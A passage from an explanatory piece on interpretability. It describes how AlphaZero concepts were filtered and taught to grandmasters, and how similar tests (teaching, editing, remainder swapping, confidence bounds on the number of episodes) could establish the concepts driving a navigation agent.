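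As a further filter, the researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activations produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

The researchers presented the surviving concepts as puzzles, so they didn't need to name them. No list written in advance could have included these concepts, but after studying examples, four top grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves than they had before. Four people are too few to establish how reliably such concepts can be taught, but the result shows that a concept can be useful and learnable without having a name.

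Much of this procedure could work for navigation. A GRU agent doesn't search through possible continuations, but a simulator can produce the rejected line by returning to an earlier step and forcing a different action. Researchers could also apply the teaching test by training an early version of the agent on steps that exemplify a candidate concept and checking whether it improves more in new rooms than it does after training on random steps. They could then discard failed candidates before spending time trying to describe them.

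### When to stop searching

This search could go on indefinitely, because there is always another feature to examine. How complete the list must be depends on its purpose, so researchers should choose the purpose and set the pass marks before they start. The rule proposed below combines the tests so far.

| Purpose | Checks the list must pass | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The concepts are decodable in new rooms, including during failures, and they distinguish most failures in a fresh sample | The causes of rarer failures |
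| Claiming that the agent uses a concept | Editing that concept changes behaviour as predicted, matched random edits don't, and other listed concepts remain intact | Any number of other concepts |
| Claiming that nothing else drives the agent | The completeness score is near 1 for every important action without leakage, none of the searches finds a candidate that improves it in new rooms, and replacing the remainder of the hidden state has no effect | Concepts that matter only outside the tested situations |

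A partial list is useful for debugging if it covers the failures in question and points to faults that engineers can confirm and fix. Ahmed and colleagues' list would be good enough to warn an operator that something is wrong, but not to identify the fault.

A claim about one concept doesn't require a complete list, but the editing test has to rule out the listed concepts most likely to be confused with it. If an edit to target visibility also changes the decoded distance, the claim has to cover both. A concept found by a search must pass the editing test on episodes not used in that search.

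The claim that nothing else drives the agent needs a test that doesn't depend on choosing units or features. Researchers can split the hidden state into the part that the concepts predict and the remainder, then exchange only the remainder:

$$\tilde h_t = \hat h(c_t) + r'_t$$

Here $c_t$ contains the coarsely rounded concept values decoded from the agent's own state, and $r'_t$ is the remainder from another episode with the same goal. Using consecutive remainders from that episode keeps them changing slowly, as they usually do. If the agent still follows the same routes and fails in the same places, the remainder had little influence on its behaviour. If it gets lost, a concept may be missing from the list, or the combined state may be one the agent could never have produced, so a pass is much more informative than a failure.

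The test episodes should concentrate on decisions that matter and include scenes that separate concepts which normally occur together, such as bowls on the floor and worktops without bowls. Suppose researchers examine $n$ independent episodes and the list explains every decisive move. At 95% confidence, the true rate $p$ of episodes with an unexplained decisive move could still be as high as about $3/n$, which comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. After 300 such episodes near a staircase, up to 1% of episodes there could still involve something missing from the list. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 episodes without an unexplained decisive move, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a physical robot.
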